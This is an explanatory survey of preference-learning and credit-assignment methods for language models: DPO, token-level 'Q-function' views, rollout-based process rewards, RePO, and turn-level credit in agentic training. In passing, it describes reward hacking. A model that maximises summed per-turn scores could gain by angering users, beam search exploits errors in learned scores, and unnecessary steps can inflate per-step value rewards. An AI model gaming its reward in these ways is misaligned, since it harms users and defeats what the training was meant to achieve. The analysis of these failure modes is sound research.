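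Adding up the scores over several turns to make training account for later turns would be unsafe, because comparisons of answers to the same prompt leave each prompt's baseline undetermined. For example, adding 10 to the score of every answer to an angry user changes none of the comparisons, but a model that maximised the total over a conversation would then gain by making users angry. Knox and colleagues suggest fitting a multi-turn reward with the regret model instead, but estimating the optimal advantages remains a research problem for models of this size.

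### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the usual training objective, which rewards high scores and penalises departures from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it was before this stage of training:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

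The derivation has four steps:

1. The best policy for this objective raises the probability of each answer in proportion to the exponential of its score:
$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$
2. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over all possible answers, so nobody can compute it directly.
3. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives
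$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$
4. The logistic rule uses only the difference between two scores. Both answers have the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels, and the preference probability depends only on the two policies.

Training then adjusts the language model until the log-ratios predict the recorded preferences. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with scores of 1 and 0, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and $\beta = 1$. The best policy gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. Their log-ratios are 0.38 and -0.62, which differ by 1, as the scores do.

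The missing 0.62 is $\beta \log Z(x)$, the soft value of the prompt, which is the highest expected score a policy can reach after subtracting the penalty. The log-ratio is therefore the score minus a state value, which makes it a soft optimal advantage. DPO starts from a return-based utility, but the log-ratio it learns is a value-based one. Contrastive preference learning has the same structure without the reference policy.

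### Whole answers and partial ones

DPO's original derivation treats a complete answer as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, repeat it for single tokens. If $r_t$ is the reward for token $a_t$ and $V^*$ the soft value under the same penalty, then

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

Adding this up over $n$ tokens cancels the values in between:

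$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V^*(s_n) - V^*(s_0).$$

Two complete answers to the same prompt have the same $V^*(s_0)$, which cancels when they are compared, and $V^*(s_n)$ is zero because nothing follows the end marker. The log-ratios therefore predict the same preferences as the rewards. For partial answers to the same prompt, $V^*(s_n)$ does not cancel, so the sum of log-ratios also measures how promising the text is at the point where it stops.

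Suppose a prompt asks for a proof. A bold opening leads to a complete proof (score 2) or a failed one (score 0), and a safe opening always leads to a partial proof (score 1). The reference policy gives each option equal probability at every choice, and $\beta = 1$.

| Text | Reward so far | Sum of log-ratios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bold opening only | 0 | 0.19 |
| Safe opening only | 0 | -0.24 |
| Bold opening, complete proof | 2 | 0.76 |
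| Safe opening, partial proof | 1 | -0.24 |
| Bold opening, failed proof | 0 | -1.24 |

For the finished answers, the differences between log-ratios equal the differences between scores. For the openings alone, partial return predicts indifference, while the log-ratios give the bold opening a 61% probability of being preferred. That probability reflects how the text is expected to continue, assuming that a policy trained on these scores writes the rest.

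*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) argues that a preference model for whole answers does not model preferences between partial ones. The trained policy still implies a score for every partial answer, but no one has checked those scores against human judgement. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) makes the link to segments explicit by deriving a token-level preference model that is equivalent to the regret model.

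The token-level result also explains why the paper's subtitle calls a language model "secretly a Q-function". A language model uses a softmax to turn its raw scores for the possible next tokens, called logits, into probabilities. A soft-optimal policy turns action values into probabilities in the same way, so the logits of any language model are soft optimal action values for some reward function. Adding a constant to all the logits in one state changes the implied rewards by potential shaping but does not change the policy.

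In principle, unlimited comparisons of whole answers determine the best policy and therefore every token's log-ratio. Real datasets contain only a few answers per prompt, so how credit is divided among tokens depends on how the network generalises. Rafailov and colleagues looked at this in a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary to 250k and the job to a management position. The log-ratios changed mainly at the incorrect tokens. This is encouraging, but one example doesn't measure how reliably log-ratios locate errors.

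They also tested the scores of partial answers with beam search, which extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable. Keeping five candidates improved the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4. With more candidates, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, which is a typical sign that a search is exploiting errors in a learned score.

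### Scoring steps by rolling out

A mathematical solution divides naturally into steps, and a program can check its final answer. An outcome reward model scores the finished solution, while a process reward model scores each step. Having people label the steps is expensive. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced human labels with rollouts. They cut a solution off after a step, had a language model called the completer finish it several times, and counted how many attempts reached the correct answer.

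A partial solution can be labeled by having a completer try to finish it several times. The soft label is the fraction of attempts that succeed, and the hard label is 1 if any attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the soft label estimates the partial solution's state value under the completer's policy, as explained in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection* (2025). The hard label also depends on the number of attempts. If the completer succeeds 10% of the time, eight attempts have a 57% chance of producing a hard label of 1.

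Either label for the same step can therefore change with the completer. A strong completer may recover from a mistake, which gives a wrong step a good score, while a weak one may fail to finish a correct but difficult argument. *SCAN* (2025) concludes that a model trained on such labels estimates only the completer's chance of success, not whether the step is correct.

Wang and colleagues compared their labels with human annotations of 160 steps. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four attempts, the hard labels were 86% accurate, but more attempts reduced accuracy because lucky successes became more common. Soft labels moved closer to the annotations as the number of attempts grew. Larger completers gave better labels, and a completer that had not been trained on the questions gave much worse ones.

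Soft labels are also noisy when they are estimated from only a few attempts. If the true chance of success is 50%, eight attempts give a label with a standard error of about 18 percentage points. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore proposes treating the label as a count of successes rather than as the exact probability. This accounts for sampling error but not for the effect of the choice of completer.

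Rollout scores were still useful. The table shows the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small model of that time, on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school level) and MATH (competition level), after different kinds of training:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Outcome score at the end | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| Rollout-based score after every step | 84.1% | 33.0% |

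The process model was better than a majority vote at selecting solutions before it was used to train the policy, but worse afterwards. Before reinforcement learning, using it to choose among 256 solutions gave 37.3% accuracy on a 500-problem subset of MATH, compared with 35.1% for the vote. After reinforcement learning, the process model gave 41.1% and the vote 42.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute this reversal to a reward model too weak for the improved policy. Training may also have changed which steps the policy could continue to a correct answer, which may have contributed, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect.

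Using a value as the reward after every step also carries the risk that Marklund and colleagues describe. Two unnecessary steps that leave the chance of success at 0.9 would add 1.8 to the total reward. Rewarding the change in value avoids this, since those steps would then add nothing. Process advantage verifiers, which *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) summarises, combine the current policy's rollout score with the progress a step brings under a separate reference policy, so the designer has to choose two policies.

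### Regret-based preference optimisation

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that people judge an unfinished argument by where it is likely to lead and by what the writer could have done instead. Their method, regret-based preference optimisation (RePO), adapts policy-labeled preference learning to language models. It scores an answer by

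$$u(y) = \alpha \sum_t \left[\log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} - \bar{D}(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

and puts the difference between two such scores into the logistic rule. The log-ratio is DPO's score. $\bar{D}$ again measures how far the behaviour policy, here the model that wrote the answer, departs from the learned policy $\pi$ in the text that follows. RePO estimates it from the rest of the recorded answer, averaged over the tokens. A variant for datasets without the writer's probabilities assumes that the writer always chooses the recorded token.

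Kim and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models. For general questions, they used about 16,000 pairs of answers that GPT-5-mini had scored. For mathematics, they used more than 60,000 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The baselines were DPO, three variants of it, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), whose loss function is based on prospect theory. The figures for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are win rates on tests in which a language model judges the answers.

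| Test and model size | DPO | KTO | RePO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length, 1.7B | 23.9% | 34.7% | 36.6% |
| Arena-Hard, 1.7B | 23.4% | 30.4% | 27.1% |
| Arena-Hard, 4B | 44.5% | 63.9% | 60.1% |
| GSM8K, 1.7B | 77.3% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GSM8K, 4B | 87.9% | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| MATH, 1.7B | 53.4% | 54.4% | 54.5% |
| MATH, 4B | 56.7% | 67.4% | 65.5% |

RePO clearly beats DPO here, but it does not clearly beat KTO. When the mathematics tests were repeated with random sampling and five seeds, KTO beat RePO on MATH at both model sizes, by 1.4 and 2.9 points. On Minerva, a harder set of problems, RePO kept a lead of about four points over KTO with the smaller model but trailed it by five with the larger one.

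Even RePO's advantage over DPO is hard to attribute to regret. In the mathematics experiments, only RePO and its variant were tuned, and their learning rate ended up ten times that of the baselines. DPO's MATH score for the 4B model also varies within the paper, from 56.7% in the main comparison to 63.7% in a later one, a difference nearly as large as RePO's lead.

Another problem for the psychological argument is that no person supplied any of the labels. In mathematics, the label depended only on whether the final answer was correct, so a return-based model describes the labeling perfectly, and RePO can't have gained by describing it better. All the original pairs were also complete answers to the same prompt, where the return and regret models of Knox and colleagues agree. The experiments do test the extra term $\bar{D}$ and the changed settings together. The variant that ignores the probabilities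 of the policy that wrote the answer did about as well as the full method, so knowing which policy wrote it was apparently not essential. As with policy-labeled preference learning, the extra weight on later tokens could explain some of the gain.

In one experiment with partial answers, Kim and colleagues cut up to 80 tokens off the end of correct solutions and labeled each shortened version as worse than the full one. Adding 31,500 such pairs raised DPO's GSM8K score from 72.6% to 77.7% with the smaller model, while RePO's stayed at about 80%. They infer that RePO already favors finished solutions without training on such pairs. The result fits that explanation, but a better-tuned method would also gain less from extra data.

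### Outcome scores against step scores

Process models appeared to outperform outcome models in early work on mathematics, but that result has not held everywhere. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared discriminative and generative versions of both kinds in 14 domains. Discriminative models output a score directly, while generative models write out their assessment first. The discriminative outcome and process models performed about equally well. Among the generative models, the outcome model gave consistent gains in every domain, and the process model was not competitive.

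The paper attributes this result to errors in the step labels, which came from a language model, and to the difficulty of judging long solutions that correct themselves. In such solutions, a step's correctness can differ from its value. A wrong step that the writer later repairs is incorrect, but its value under that writer's policy may be high. Because the labels did not come from rollouts, the comparison is evidence against noisy step labels more than against value-based scores.

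Credit is harder to assign when an agent searches the web or uses tools over many turns. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same task and standardises their final scores. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets about +1.7 and each failure about -0.6. *TreeHCA* (2026) describes how the outcome-based version gives an attempt's standardised score to every token the model generated in it. A useless search in a successful attempt therefore gets the same credit as the search that found the answer.

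Recent methods estimate how much each turn contributed. *TRACE* (2026) estimates a value at each tool call and credits a turn with the change in value from one call to the next. *LOTAPO* (2026) measures how a turn affects the probability that the current policy assigns to the correct answer. Its scores therefore change with the policy during training, and it doesn't need a separate process model that could go out of date.

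Both keep the final outcome in the training signal. *Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (2026) does too, adding the outcome score only at the last turn and passing it back through a discounted return. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a score of 1 at the last of four turns would contribute 0.73 to the first turn before normalisation, whereas GRPO would credit all four turns equally. Keeping the outcome is a sensible precaution because a turn can raise an estimated value without making success more likely.

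The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) reports that one hybrid of checkable rewards and a language model's judgements did significantly better than either alone, because it used each where it was most reliable. Another method in the survey derives a score for each turn from outcomes without training a separate reward model. In tutoring and recommendation tasks, it was competitive with trained turn-level critics and needed far less computation.

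Scoring every turn may also be too fine-grained. *HISR* (2026) argues that turn-level scores are often unreliable, so it rewards longer segments that correspond to sub-goals. The paper lists as a limitation that its raw segment scores tend to be high towards the end of a task. A value-based score would show the same pattern in successful runs, because the chance of success rises as the agent approaches the goal, whether or not the last few actions mattered most.
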